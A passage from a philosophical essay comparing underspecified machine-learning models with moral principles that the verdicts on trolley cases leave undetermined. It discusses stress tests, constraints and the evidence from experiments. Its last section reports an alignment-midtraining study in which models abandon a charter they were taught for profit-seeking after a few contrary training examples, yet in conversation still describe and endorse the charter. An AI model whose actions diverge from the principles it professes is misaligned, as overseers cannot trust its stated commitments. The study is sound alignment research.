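Avoiding comparisons between theories has a drawback too. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson shows that three methods that avoid them, namely following one's favourite theory, the Borda rule and rescaling, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person gives any credence. So people who want to hedge have to either compare theories on uncertain grounds or accept that their choices may sometimes look bad according to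 every theory they take seriously.

### Whether it is arbitrary to pick one principle

Someone who adopts one moral principle and ignores its rivals may face a complaint that critics have made about predictive models. If a bank's model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant can ask why the bank used the model that refused it. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022, as Haghighat and colleagues recount.

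Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss ensembles and random choice as possible remedies. Singh and Castillo object that ensembles are harder to interpret and that the people affected often dislike random choice. For prisoners in Catalonia, they propose using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models gives a person, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

On the people released in 2019, this rule wrongly classed 28% of those who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with an average of 43% for the models that the search started from. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. Its overall accuracy was higher, 71% compared with 65%, partly because most people don't reoffend. The training data left out people who hadn't reoffended but had been released less than five years earlier, which may have made all the models too pessimistic. The same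 rule could do worse elsewhere.

The same complaint can be made about moral principles. Suppose a railway adopts R2 because its ethics adviser happened to think of pushing first. Later an employee diverts a trolley towards a man on a looped track. The man could object that R1 fits the adviser's verdicts just as well and would have protected him. The railway could truthfully reply that it treats everyone on a looped track alike. But adopting R2 still puts people on looped tracks at risk and protects people on narrow footbridges, and the only reason is the order of the adviser's thoughts.

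The complaint is weaker if the railway has a reason for R2 that doesn't come from the verdicts. It might say that pushing people is a more direct attack on them than diverting a trolley. The man may disagree, but he can argue with this reason, whereas he could hardly argue with a remark about which idea came first. It is hard to give such a reason for choosing one model's weights over another's, so moral principles are easier to justify than models in this respect. But this is true only if the person adopting the principle has a reason beyond its good fit with the verdicts.

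We could also copy Singh and Castillo's rule and forbid an act if any of the four principles forbids it. This is the same as adopting R4. It protects the man on the track, but the five people in the trolley's path could complain that two of the four principles would have let the agent save them. Because someone dies under either option, no rule can resolve the doubt in everyone's favour. If we included R5, the rule would forbid diverting the trolley even towards a volunteer.

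Hedging raises a similar problem when other people bear the risk. Van de Poel argues in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that expected choiceworthiness is the wrong procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable, partly because we can't compare the moral theories and partly because the decisions would not be justifiable. The woman with £20 can hedge between her own moral views without defending her credences to anyone, but an agent at the trolley switch would be asking someone to die because of the agent's own credences.

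### Choosing principles for an ensemble

An ensemble of principles can still help us find cases that the verdicts leave open, and it can sometimes identify an action that is reasonable whichever principle is right. Both uses depend on varied principles. Reward models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than models that differed only in their last stage of training. If the same holds for moral principles, five principles from people with different upbringings and education should reveal more open cases than five drafts by the same philosopher.

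Treating unanimous agreement among principles as permission would be risky, especially for someone who has gone looking for it. A person who considers hundreds of plans until one satisfies all their principles is searching much like a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer. The plan may be good, or the principles may all be wrong about it in the same way.

We also can't learn from an ensemble which of its members is right. When R1 to R4 give different verdicts on the loop dilemma, we learn that the case needs thought, but we have to judge it ourselves before we can reject any of them.

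## Stress tests, or new cases that separate rival principles

Engineers whose models disagree can use stress tests to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a "contract", an explicit statement of how a model should behave. Held-out tests always check the same contract, but someone has to specify the contract for a stress test. For example, an engineer has to decide that a model should recognise cows anywhere, then find photographs of cows on beaches to test it.

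### Groups, sources and single details

A *stratified* test divides the cases into groups and compares a model's results across them. Engineers use such tests to check, for example, whether a model works equally well for people with different skin types. A stratified test of a moral principle would check whether the principle fits the verdicts equally well in every group.

Whether a stress test separates two rules depends on which groups of cases someone thinks to compare. In the running example, "always permissible" and "wrong when M" each match six of the eight verdicts. If we group the cases by consent, "always permissible" matches every verdict where the victim consents and half of the others, while "wrong when M" does the reverse. If we group them by whether the agent works for the railway, both rules match 75% of the verdicts in each group, so the test doesn't separate them.

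This kind of test can also point to bad verdicts. After the judge who held a grudge wrongly condemned a railway employee, R1 matched all four verdicts about other agents but only three of the four about employees. Either R1 leaves out something about employees or the judge is unfair to them. But grouping the original verdicts cannot separate R1 to R4, because all four match every verdict.

A *shifted* test uses cases from a different source. Engineers either alter the original inputs, for example by pixelating photographs, or collect new ones differently. We could similarly take a principle fitted to railway cases and test it on cases about buses. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) used a case devised by the philosopher Peter Railton, in which a suicide bomber rushes at the doors of a crowded bus as you step off. You can push another passenger into the bomber,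 which will kill them both but save five people on board. In the version where harm to the passenger is the means of rescue, 55.9% of participants said you should push.

This case matches the footbridge dilemma on all four features. It has M and P but not C, and the agent doesn't work for the railway. All four principles therefore forbid the push. If our judge agrees with the majority, no rule that uses only these features can fit both verdicts, so we need a longer list of features.

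A *contrastive* test changes one detail of a case and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If we require that the agent's job make no difference, the mush principle fails, because it forbids a bystander to divert the trolley in the loop dilemma but permits a railway employee to do it. In other tests the answer should change, for example from "wrong" to "permissible" when we add consent to the footbridge dilemma.

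A new case can easily change two details when it was meant to change one. Railton asked students about two cases in which a gesture leads a man to step in front of a trolley. In one, you wave five workers off the track, and a sixth man misunderstands and steps onto it. In the other, you beckon to a large man, whose body then stops the trolley. Railton found that 87% would wave but only 42% would beckon, and suggested that beckoning is a worse betrayal of trust. But the man's death is a side effect in the first case and the means of rescue in the second. McHugh and colleagues wrote the two missing combinations of gesture and role, and gave all four cases to 305 students. The gesture made no difference. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), they rated the act 5.02 on average when the death was a side effect and 3.22 when it was the means. Railton's pair had the same fault as the footbridge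 and switch dilemmas, which differ in both M and P.

### Two cases that separate R1 to R4

Verdicts on two new cases are enough to choose among the four principles. In the first case, the agent pulls a lever that drops a man, without his consent, through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, where his body stops it. In the second, a man is standing on a narrow footbridge between the agent and the switch. The agent pushes him aside, also without his consent, to reach the switch, and he falls to his death.

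| Case | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor (M without P) | wrong | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| Pushed aside (P without M) | permissible | wrong | permissible | wrong |

If the judge says using the trapdoor is wrong, R1 and R4 remain. If the judge then permits pushing the man aside, only R1 remains. Each of the other three pairs of verdicts would also leave exactly one principle.

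The same two verdicts leave 64 of the 256 rules that fit, since each halves the number. One of the 64 agrees with R1 except that it lets railway employees use the trapdoor. The judge considered only bystanders, so the verdicts don't rule it out. If we assume that the agent's job never matters, four rules remain, and they differ only about victims who consent. If we also assume that consent always makes the act permissible, only R1 remains. So the two verdicts single out R1 only because we have already dismissed most of its rivals on other grounds.

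The second case also depends on how we read M. Greene and colleagues class pushing someone aside as harm used as a means, because the agent must make a separate, harmful movement to reach the switch. On that reading the case has both M and P, like the footbridge dilemma, and permitting it would contradict a verdict the judge has already given. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that the agent, strictly speaking, needs only the push, not the harm. In the running example M concerns the harm, so we can treat the case as P without M. Anyone who disagrees can use the collision on the narrow footbridge instead, where the agent simply runs into the man.

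### What people judge when force and means come apart

Several experiments have used cases like these. Greene and colleagues first varied personal force in versions of the footbridge dilemma where harming the man was always the means of saving the others. Each participant rated the acceptability of the act in one version on a nine-point scale. Participants found pushing the man with a pole no more acceptable than pushing him by hand, and dropping him through a trapdoor no more acceptable from a distance than from beside him. But they found using the trapdoor significantly more acceptable than pushing with the pole.

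The same pattern appeared in a story about an overloaded speedboat, where the driver can save five swimmers only by getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory, pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing with an oar 2.33. Accelerating so that the passenger fell off the back scored 3.3.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the trolley experiment, run as part of a study in 45 countries. On a nine-point scale, the push with the pole scored lower than the trapdoor by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones. The trapdoor scored between 1.0 and 1.5 points lower than the ordinary switch dilemma, although neither involves personal force. R2 and R3 predict only the first difference, and R1 and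 R4 predict only the second.

The main analysis left out 81% of the 27,502 participants, often because they already knew such dilemmas, but both differences remained when the researchers included everyone. A more serious problem is that the trapdoor and the switch differ in more than M. Pulling the switch redirects a trolley, while opening the trapdoor drops a man onto the tracks, and Greene and colleagues suspect people see the drop as a further harm.

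Two analyses covered all four combinations of means and force. Greene and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, which used the same scale as the speedboat dilemma. McHugh and colleagues gave each of 2,213 people four stories, one per combination. The last column gives their statistical model's estimate of the share who would act.

| Kind of case | 19 dilemmas (1 to 7) | Four stories (1 to 7) | Would act |
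|---|---|---|---|
| Neither M nor P | 4.25 | 4.5 | 79% |
| P without M | 4.53 | 3.8 | 67% |
| M without P | 3.58 | 3.7 | 55% |
| Both M and P | 2.92 | 3.3 | 47% |

In the 19 dilemmas, force made an act less acceptable only when the harm was a means. In the four stories, force mattered whether the harm was a means or a side effect, but that distinction mattered about twice as much as force. Bago and colleagues found clear evidence in Western countries that force and harm as a means reinforce each other, but their evidence from Eastern countries was inconclusive. *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. It found that people do distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, but the size of the difference depends mainly on whether the agent makes personal contact with the victim.

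These figures are averages, so we can't tell from them which principle any particular person follows. Suppose 47% of people would permit all four kinds of act and 21% would forbid them all, while 20% follow R1, 8% follow R2 and 4% follow R4. This population would produce exactly the percentages in the last column. The percentages would be the same if the 47% and 21% stayed fixed but 12% of people followed R1, nobody followed R2, 8% followed R3 and 12% followed R4.

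The average ratings don't support R1 over R2 on our two separating cases either. In the experiments by Greene and colleagues, participants rated both the trapdoor and pushing someone aside at about 5 out of 9, the middle of the scale. Many people would therefore dispute our judge's two verdicts.

### How reliable the new verdicts are

Unlike the label on a photograph of a cow, either of the judge's new verdicts may be a mistake. We can work out how much this matters. Suppose that one of R1 to R4 is right and that we start with equal confidence in each. Suppose also that the judge has a probability *r* of being right about each new case, independently of the other. The judge condemns the trapdoor and permits pushing the man aside. If R1 is right, both verdicts are correct, which has probability *r*<sup>2</sup>. If R3 or R4 is right, one verdict is a mistake, and if R2 is right, both are. Our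 confidence in each principle should then be:

| Judge's reliability (*r*) | R1 | R3 | R4 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| 80% | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| 60% | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |

With a reliability of 60%, R1 is the favourite but is still more likely to be wrong than right.

We have reason to expect judgments about strange cases to be less reliable. In a study that McHugh and colleagues cite, 56% of 2,612 people approved of diverting the trolley in the loop dilemma. Among 41 of Railton's students, 90% did. The gap is too large to be chance, although people taking an ethics class may differ from the public.

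Wording may also have affected the results. Some earlier studies compared the loop dilemma with a version in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so that his death is only a side effect. People found the loop dilemma less acceptable. Greene and colleagues point out that the loop dilemma's text called the man a "heavy object", while the other version used those words for the weight. With their own wording, they found no significant difference.

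People may also be judging a different case from the one in the story. Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely the plan was to work in real life. Those who expected a worse result than the story described rated the act as less acceptable. Perhaps they were partly judging a push that kills one man and saves nobody. The researchers caution that these participants may instead have disliked the act first and found a reason afterwards.

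Comparisons between cases may be more stable than verdicts on single cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge dilemmas. In every country, approval of acting was highest in the switch dilemma, lower in the loop and lowest in the footbridge. Overall approval varied, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that it was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

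A person who ranked the three cases in this order would treat both M and P as relevant, since each step in the ranking changes only one of them. A rule that only sorts acts into wrong and permissible can't express such a ranking, so R1 to R4 may all be too crude.

Even if everyone gave the same verdicts, they could all be mistaken. Many philosophers defend the *doctrine of double effect*, on which harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means, partly because it matches our intuitions about cases. Greene and colleagues reply that these intuitions also depend on whether the agent uses muscle power, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral principle. Suppose our judge permits using the trapdoor because pulling a lever doesn't feel violent. We could reject R1 or conclude that the judge's feelings about force are distorting the verdict.

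### Which cases to fit

Powers uses *Gettier cases* as a model for deciding which cases to fit. Philosophers test definitions of knowledge with these cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Powers's students can usually invent good ones in five minutes, which suggests that a simple rule generates them. Powers recommends prioritising moral cases that a single simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. This favours the switch and footbridge dilemmas over Kamm's Tractor Cases.

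This advice is for people building models, who are allowed to simplify. A moral law has no exceptions, so anyone who claims to have found such a law also has to say what it implies about tractors. Powers doesn't say how to tell when a rule for generating cases has become too complex.

One reply is that unusual cases are often the only ones that separate rival principles, and Powers gives no way to identify the important ones. However, a case can combine features in an unusual way and still be simple. The trapdoor case has M without P, as the first Tractor Case does, but it contains only one threat and is about as easy to follow as the footbridge dilemma. We can generate it by replacing the push in that dilemma with a lever. This is a simple rule of the kind Powers recommends, and also how engineers construct a contrastive test. So when a simple case separates the principles, we can follow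 Powers's advice and still choose between them.

Some principles may disagree only about complicated cases. We could then give our verdicts on those cases less weight without ignoring them. A verdict from a judge who is right 95% of the time favours the principle it matches over one it contradicts by 19 to 1. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. It would take eight independent verdicts at 60% reliability, all in agreement, to outweigh one at 95%. If the same person judged eight variations on the Tractor Case in one afternoon, the verdicts would be far from independent.

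### Tests that need no new verdict

We can run some stress tests without knowing the right answer. We change a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether it does. For example, we can change the victim's name, or describe the same outcome as "one person will die" instead of "five people will live". *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) lists text length, style and question format among the influences on people's moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments on whether people judge options differently when they read about lives saved rather than lives lost.

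These tests can show that a judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge considers 100 cases, each worded two ways, and gives the two wordings different verdicts in 20 cases. In each of those 20 pairs exactly one verdict is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong and the judge's reliability is at most 90%. Reliability could be far lower, because the judge may be wrong about both wordings of other cases.

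An exact rule such as R1 can't respond to a victim's name, because names aren't among its features. But a name might still influence the person or program that decides whether M holds, or anyone applying a vague list of principles. Exact rules can also fail other tests. If we require that the agent's job make no difference, only 16 of the 256 rules pass, and we can work this out without asking the judge anything. We could also build the requirement into the principle from the start. R1 to R4 all pass because none of them mentions the agent's job, so this test doesn't help us choose between them.

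A requirement of this kind can also imply a verdict that is easy to miss. Suppose someone proposes that replacing a push with a lever should never change the answer. Because the judge has already condemned the push in the footbridge dilemma, the proposal implies that using the trapdoor is wrong, which rules out R2 and R3, even though it sounds like the requirement about names. Anyone who accepts R2 would reject the proposal, since they think the push is what makes the act wrong. Even the requirement about the agent's job is controversial if railway employees have special duties to the people on their tracks.

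## Added constraints, or requirements that the verdicts do not supply

The requirement that the agent's job make no difference is a *constraint*. It limits which principles we consider, and it doesn't come from the eight verdicts. Engineers use constraints to choose between models that fit the same data equally well. Philosophers can choose between principles in the same way, but they need a reason to accept the constraint.

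### How engineers use constraints

D'Amour and colleagues note that engineers can resolve underspecification by adding criteria for choosing among models with equally good scores. Some criteria come from outside data, such as the clinical study in the epidemic example, or a survey of how often people meet, which could help determine the infection rate.

Another kind of criterion is an *invariance*, which requires the model's output to stay the same when a certain feature changes. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The networks relied partly on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered, and both reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health. When the researchers shifted the recorded times, the effect on predictions varied greatly between two networks that differed only in their seed. An engineer who wants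 predictions to depend on the patient's body can withhold the time from the network. In a preliminary test, a network trained without it was just as accurate on held-out records.

D'Amour and colleagues expect constraints to reduce held-out accuracy little, if at all, when underspecification is the main problem, because some of the equally accurate models already satisfy them. Constraints that correct structural failures can reduce it more. For example, one network diagnosed skin cancer partly from ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks can carry information that isn't otherwise visible in the photograph, so a network that ignores them will probably do worse on held-out photographs, though it could still be better for patients whom no doctor has examined yet.

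No single list of constraints suits every model, because a feature irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. D'Amour and colleagues therefore think constraints have to be specific to the application. They also prefer such constraints to averaging all the equally accurate models, some of which may be known to fail on new inputs. Engineers can still average, but only over the models that satisfy the constraints.

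### What each requirement leaves in the running example

Suppose we require that P make no difference, so that two cases differing only in P must get the same verdict. Reversing P in any unjudged case gives a case where M and P have the same value, and the judge has already given a verdict on every such case. The loop dilemma therefore gets the same verdict as the footbridge dilemma, "wrong", and the collision on the narrow footbridge gets the same verdict as the switch dilemma, "permissible". The same reasoning decides all eight unjudged cases, and only R1 remains.

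If we instead require that M make no difference, the verdict on the loop dilemma must be "permissible", as in the switch dilemma, and the verdict on the collision must be "wrong", as in the footbridge dilemma, which leaves only R2.

Requiring that E make no difference still leaves 16 rules. Reversing E in an unjudged case gives another unjudged case, so neither case can take its verdict from the other.

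We can also borrow a constraint from Singh and Castillo, who allowed only models in which a risk factor never lowers a prisoner's score. The moral counterpart is that adding M or P to a case never makes a wrong act permissible. The judge permits pushing a volunteer off the footbridge, so harming a volunteer must also be permissible when only M or only P is present. This excludes R5, which permits pushing a volunteer but not diverting a trolley towards one.

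| Requirement | Rules that fit all eight verdicts | Short principles among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | R1 to R4 |
| E makes no difference | 16 | R1 to R4 |
| Adding M or P never makes a wrong act permissible | 16 | R1 to R4 |
| Both of the previous two | 4 | R1 to R4 |
| P makes no difference | 1 | R1 |
| M makes no difference | 1 | R2 |
| Neither M nor P makes a difference | 0 | none |

No rule can satisfy the last requirement and fit all eight verdicts. A rule that ignores both M and P must give the footbridge and switch dilemmas the same answer, but the judge gave them opposite answers, both for bystanders and for railway employees. Such a rule therefore misses at least two verdicts. Four rules miss exactly two, including "always permissible" and "wrong without consent". An engineer might take the worse fit as a sign that the constraint removed something important, while a utilitarian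 might keep the constraint and conclude that the judge was wrong about the footbridge.

We can require only that P make no difference, or only that M make no difference, and the fit stays perfect either way. The two requirements lead to opposite answers about the loop dilemma, so we can't use the fit to choose between them. Most people would accept the two weaker requirements, about E and about adding M or P, but these rule out none of the four short principles. To settle the loop dilemma, we need a requirement that people who disagree about it are likely to dispute.

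### Impartiality, consistency and simplicity

Moral philosophers often propose constraints that don't mention any feature as specific as pushing. Perhaps the least controversial is impartiality, which on a modest reading means that a verdict can't depend on who the people in a case are. Suppose we add a fifth feature, whether the victim is a friend of the judge, and all eight verdicts concern strangers. Nearly 17 million rules then fit the verdicts, and impartiality brings the number back to 256. But it doesn't help us choose among R1 to R4, because none of them mentions a particular person. It doesn't clearly support the requirement about E either, because anyone who worked for the railway might have the same special duties.

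On a more demanding reading, impartiality means that everyone's life counts equally and nothing else about the act matters. Since the agent always harms one person to save several, acting would then be permissible in all 16 cases, which contradicts two of the verdicts. Someone who accepts the modest reading hasn't agreed to this one, even though both are called impartiality.

Even the modest reading depends on a view about which differences between people are relevant. The clause about the superiority of husbands names no individual, so someone could apply it to every couple and claim to be impartial. To exclude it, we have to add that sex is irrelevant to authority in marriage, which people around Kant denied. Powers points out that a more rigid model, without such a clause, would not have implied that this inequality was acceptable. Rigidity is useful here because we know which part of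 the model to hold fixed. Holding the clause fixed and revising the principle of humanity would have made things worse.

Consistency requires us to treat like cases alike. All 65,536 rules do this, since each gives exactly one answer for each combination of features. Even the mush principle is consistent. We can't use consistency to exclude any rule until we decide which cases are alike. If we decide that the loop dilemma is like the footbridge dilemma, we have already assumed that P makes no difference between them.

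A preference for simplicity eliminates more rules. Of the 256 that fit, 240 depend on all four features, 14 depend on three, only R1 and R2 depend on two, and none depends on fewer. Preferring the rules that depend on the fewest features therefore eliminates 254 candidates, but it doesn't distinguish R1 from R2.

It isn't clear that simplicity should eliminate so many candidates. Powers would use it only when two models are the same in all other relevant respects, since a more complex model may explain more or cover a wider range of cases. In ethics it is hard to know which respects are relevant or how to weigh them against complexity. By Powers's standard, we may not even be able to prefer R1 to R3, because they fit the same verdicts but disagree about the loop dilemma, and being right about that case is surely relevant.

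Powers advises us to favour cases that a simple rule can generate. This doesn't separate R1 from R2 either, because both fit whichever of the eight verdicts we select.

### The reasons people give

We could also ask the judge for reasons. Suppose the judge says the act on the footbridge is wrong because the agent used the man as a means. On the weakest reading, this implies only that M makes a difference in some case. That excludes R2, under which M never makes a difference, and leaves the other 255 rules. On a stronger reading, the judge might mean that a bystander's push would have been permissible if the harm had been a side effect. That amounts to a verdict on a new case, and it leaves 128 rules, including R1 and R3.

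If the judge instead says that pushing never makes a difference, only R1 remains. Learning that a feature is irrelevant is therefore much more useful than learning that one is relevant.

People often can't explain their verdicts. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked 332 people about pairs of cases that differed in only one respect. In one case, a man pulls a lever that drops another man off a footbridge, and the victim's body slows a runaway boxcar that would have killed five people. In another, the lever diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man into its path. Someone falls from a footbridge in both cases, so the fall can't explain a difference in the ratings, as it might if the first case were compared with the ordinary switch case, where no one falls.

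Participants rated the first case 0.50 points less acceptable than the second on a seven-point scale. They rated pushing the man off the footbridge another 1.07 points lower than dropping him with the lever. So both harm as a means and physical contact, which is close to P, affected their ratings on average.

Cushman and colleagues then asked participants to explain ratings that followed these patterns. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the two cases that could account for the participant's ratings. For pairs that differed in physical contact, 60% of explanations were sufficient. For pairs that differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, only 32% were. In 22% of explanations for those pairs, participants said they were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17% they denied that the two cases differed morally, though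 these categories could overlap. Some also blamed mistakes in using the website or assumed facts that weren't in the story. Cushman and colleagues conclude that participants made up some of these explanations on the spot.

So if we asked our judge for a reason, the judge would be more likely to mention the push, even if both features had affected the verdict. That answer would not clearly favour R2, because Cushman and colleagues also found that people were relatively unwilling to endorse physical contact as a morally valid consideration, even though they could usually identify it.

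A reason for adding a constraint can also undermine the verdicts we meant to combine it with. Suppose our judge says, "It was the push that bothered me, but I don't think pushing should matter." The second half is the requirement that leads to R1, but the first half gives us a reason to doubt the footbridge verdicts, which we also used to reach R1. If we set aside the two verdicts against pushing without consent, one for bystanders and one for employees, four rules that ignore P fit the other six verdicts. Two of those rules, R1 and "always permissible", also ignore E.

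### Principles drawn from reasons and values

People's stated reasons can still correct a wrong guess about why they made a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extended Inverse Constitutional AI, which looks for principles behind people's choices between chatbot answers, by adding the reasons people wrote for their choices. In one example, a user types a complaint full of nonsense words, and both answers politely ask what the user means. A person who preferred the longer answer wrote that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase the complaint in English, was a little snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, someone might infer that the person preferred more detail.

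The method takes half of its principles from reasons like this one and half from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added the survey because choices between answers rarely reveal principles that chatbots already follow. If neither answer is abusive, the choice between them can't show that someone objects to abuse.

Bell and colleagues compared ten principles from their method with ten from the original one. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new list higher, two rated the old one higher and six rated them equally. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either list's principles. The largest difference was in fairness, where the old list's principles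 scored higher. Bell and colleagues suggest that people judge a list partly by how its principles work together.

We can't tell from this comparison how much the reasons helped, because the new list also drew on the survey. People who preferred the new list often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and these themes were much more common in the survey than in the reasons for particular choices, so the survey alone might have produced a similar result.

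The researchers also trained a small language model on each list. The two models performed about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. But when the researchers gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new list and 37% of those from the other model. The choice of list can therefore matter in situations that standard tests don't cover.

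But Bell and colleagues measured which principles people approve of, not which ones guide their choices. To learn that, they would have to test whether each list predicts the same people's choices in new kinds of cases. They accept that several lists may explain the same data equally well, even when people give reasons, and think this limitation is probably unavoidable. They regard their lists as candidates that the people affected should discuss and approve before anyone uses them.

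### Whether a constraint assumes its conclusion

Someone who accepts R2 could object that the requirement that P make no difference assumes R1. If the eight verdicts are right, the two are indeed equivalent, because R1 implies the requirement, and the requirement and the verdicts together imply R1. The requirement about E isn't open to this objection, because people who accept any of the four short principles can also accept it.

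The circularity objection succeeds only if we have no reason, apart from our belief in R1, to think that P is irrelevant. If we have an independent reason, the requirement about P can still be useful. Similarly, we can use a clinical study's figure for how long patients stay infectious to help forecast an epidemic's peak. This isn't circular, because the study's evidence for that figure doesn't depend on the forecast.

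Joshua Greene and Peter Singer looked for a reason of this kind in brain research. They argued that verdicts like the one against pushing the man off the footbridge come from emotional processes and deserve less trust than verdicts based on weighing consequences. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that we would first need a reason to think that emotional processes are less reliable in ethics. Calling them mental shortcuts doesn't give us that reason. Psychologists know the right answers to probability problems, so they can show that a shortcut leads to errors, but we disagree about the right answers in ethics.

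Berker argues that the better versions of the argument rely on a moral intuition about which features matter, such as the intuition that it makes no difference whether harm is "up close and personal". In his view, that intuition supports the conclusion, and the brain research is irrelevant.

If Berker is right, the claim that P makes no difference is itself a moral judgment, but it may still be reasonable. Some people are more confident that muscle power is morally irrelevant than that diverting the trolley in the loop dilemma is wrong, and they can use the first belief to support the second. Someone who thinks pushing is a more direct attack on the victim will reject the first belief, and people who are equally unsure of both will learn little by deriving one from the other.

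They could look for further cases instead. In Frances Kamm's Lazy Susan Case, which Berker discusses, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will ram into a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks this is permissible. If ramming him counts as a push, the case has P without M, and her verdict counts against R2 and R4. But her verdict is a new verdict, not a constraint, and is open to the usual doubts about reliability.

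### Teaching a language model a constraint

So far, "constraint" has meant a strict requirement that excludes every rule that breaks it. In a person, a constraint is more often a tendency. Someone who learned as a child that it is wrong to use people may give up that belief after enough experiences that seem to contradict it.

Developers of language models try to create tendencies like this through *alignment midtraining*. After a model learns to predict ordinary text, and usually before it learns to act as an assistant, they train it on documents that describe the rules or motives it should have. They hope the documents will settle what later examples leave open.

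*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this hope in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules that never mention cost, or it can maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. Some models first trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. All of them then trained on 8,192 choices in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest. These choices are like the eight verdicts in which M and P have the same value.

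The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the charter and profit favoured different crews. They also repeated the final training with 2% of the choices, 164 in all, replaced by choices that favoured only one of the two. The table gives the results for their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters. Each cell shows how often the model followed the charter, then how often it chose profit. Otherwise, it chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

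| Documents | All choices fit both | 2% favour profit only | 2% favour the charter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the choices fitted both motives, the documents largely determined what the models did. The model given charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Contrary choices cut these figures to 13% and 46%. Using about five times as many charter documents raised the 13% only to 17%.

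Baines and colleagues say that the contrary choices reversed the preference in both directions, but the model that had read about profit still chose profit more often than the charter, by 46% to 38%. The profit documents also had a considerable effect, since the model that had read unrelated text followed the charter 77% of the time with the same contrary choices. Most of the other models showed little or no resistance to the contrary choices.

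The models may have been right to change. After the replacement, a rule that maximises profit fits every training choice, while the charter fits only 98% of them. All 164 choices on which the two rules differ favour profit. Even if each had only a 60% chance of being correct, independently of the others, together they would favour profit by 1.5<sup>164</sup> to 1, or nearly 10<sup>29</sup> to 1, and it would be unreasonable to keep following the charter. But if one careless employee produced all 164, they might be little better as evidence than a single choice, and a good constraint should have held despite them. Developers who use midtraining to guard against flaws in later training have this second situation in mind.

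A further test suggests that the models weren't just following the balance of evidence. In it, 10% of the choices favoured only the charter, 10% favoured only profit and the rest fitted both. The conflicting choices cancelled out, so the documents could have determined whether the models followed the charter or profit, but most of the documents' effect disappeared.

The model that had switched to profit no longer followed the charter's rules in its choices, but in conversation it could still describe them and endorsed them about as often as the model that still followed them. Cushman and colleagues found the reverse mismatch in people whose verdicts followed a principle that they couldn't state. Either way, asking for a principle is a poor substitute for checking verdicts or choices in cases where the principle makes a difference.

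Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. The final training demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, this time using choices that followed the charter and not profit. The other two rules, a weekly limit on voyages and a way to break ties, appeared only in the documents. Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter. In the largest model, reading about it raised the rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the rate rose from 26% to 37%.

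Even these gains depended partly on examples. About half of the documents contained worked cases, and when the researchers replaced the cases for those two rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. In a second invented setting, a programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as the final training went on.

If people learn in a similar way, telling a student that pushing makes no difference may not be enough. The student may also need to see the idea applied to the loop dilemma or the trapdoor, in which case much of what the student learns might come from the example.

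Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed. The documents had no effect on the smallest models, which have four billion parameters, so the effect depends on size. Leading developers may also have better methods. The type of final training matters too. When a different model was trained with rewards instead of examples, and answered without reasoning first, the charter documents increased charter-following by only eight percentage points.

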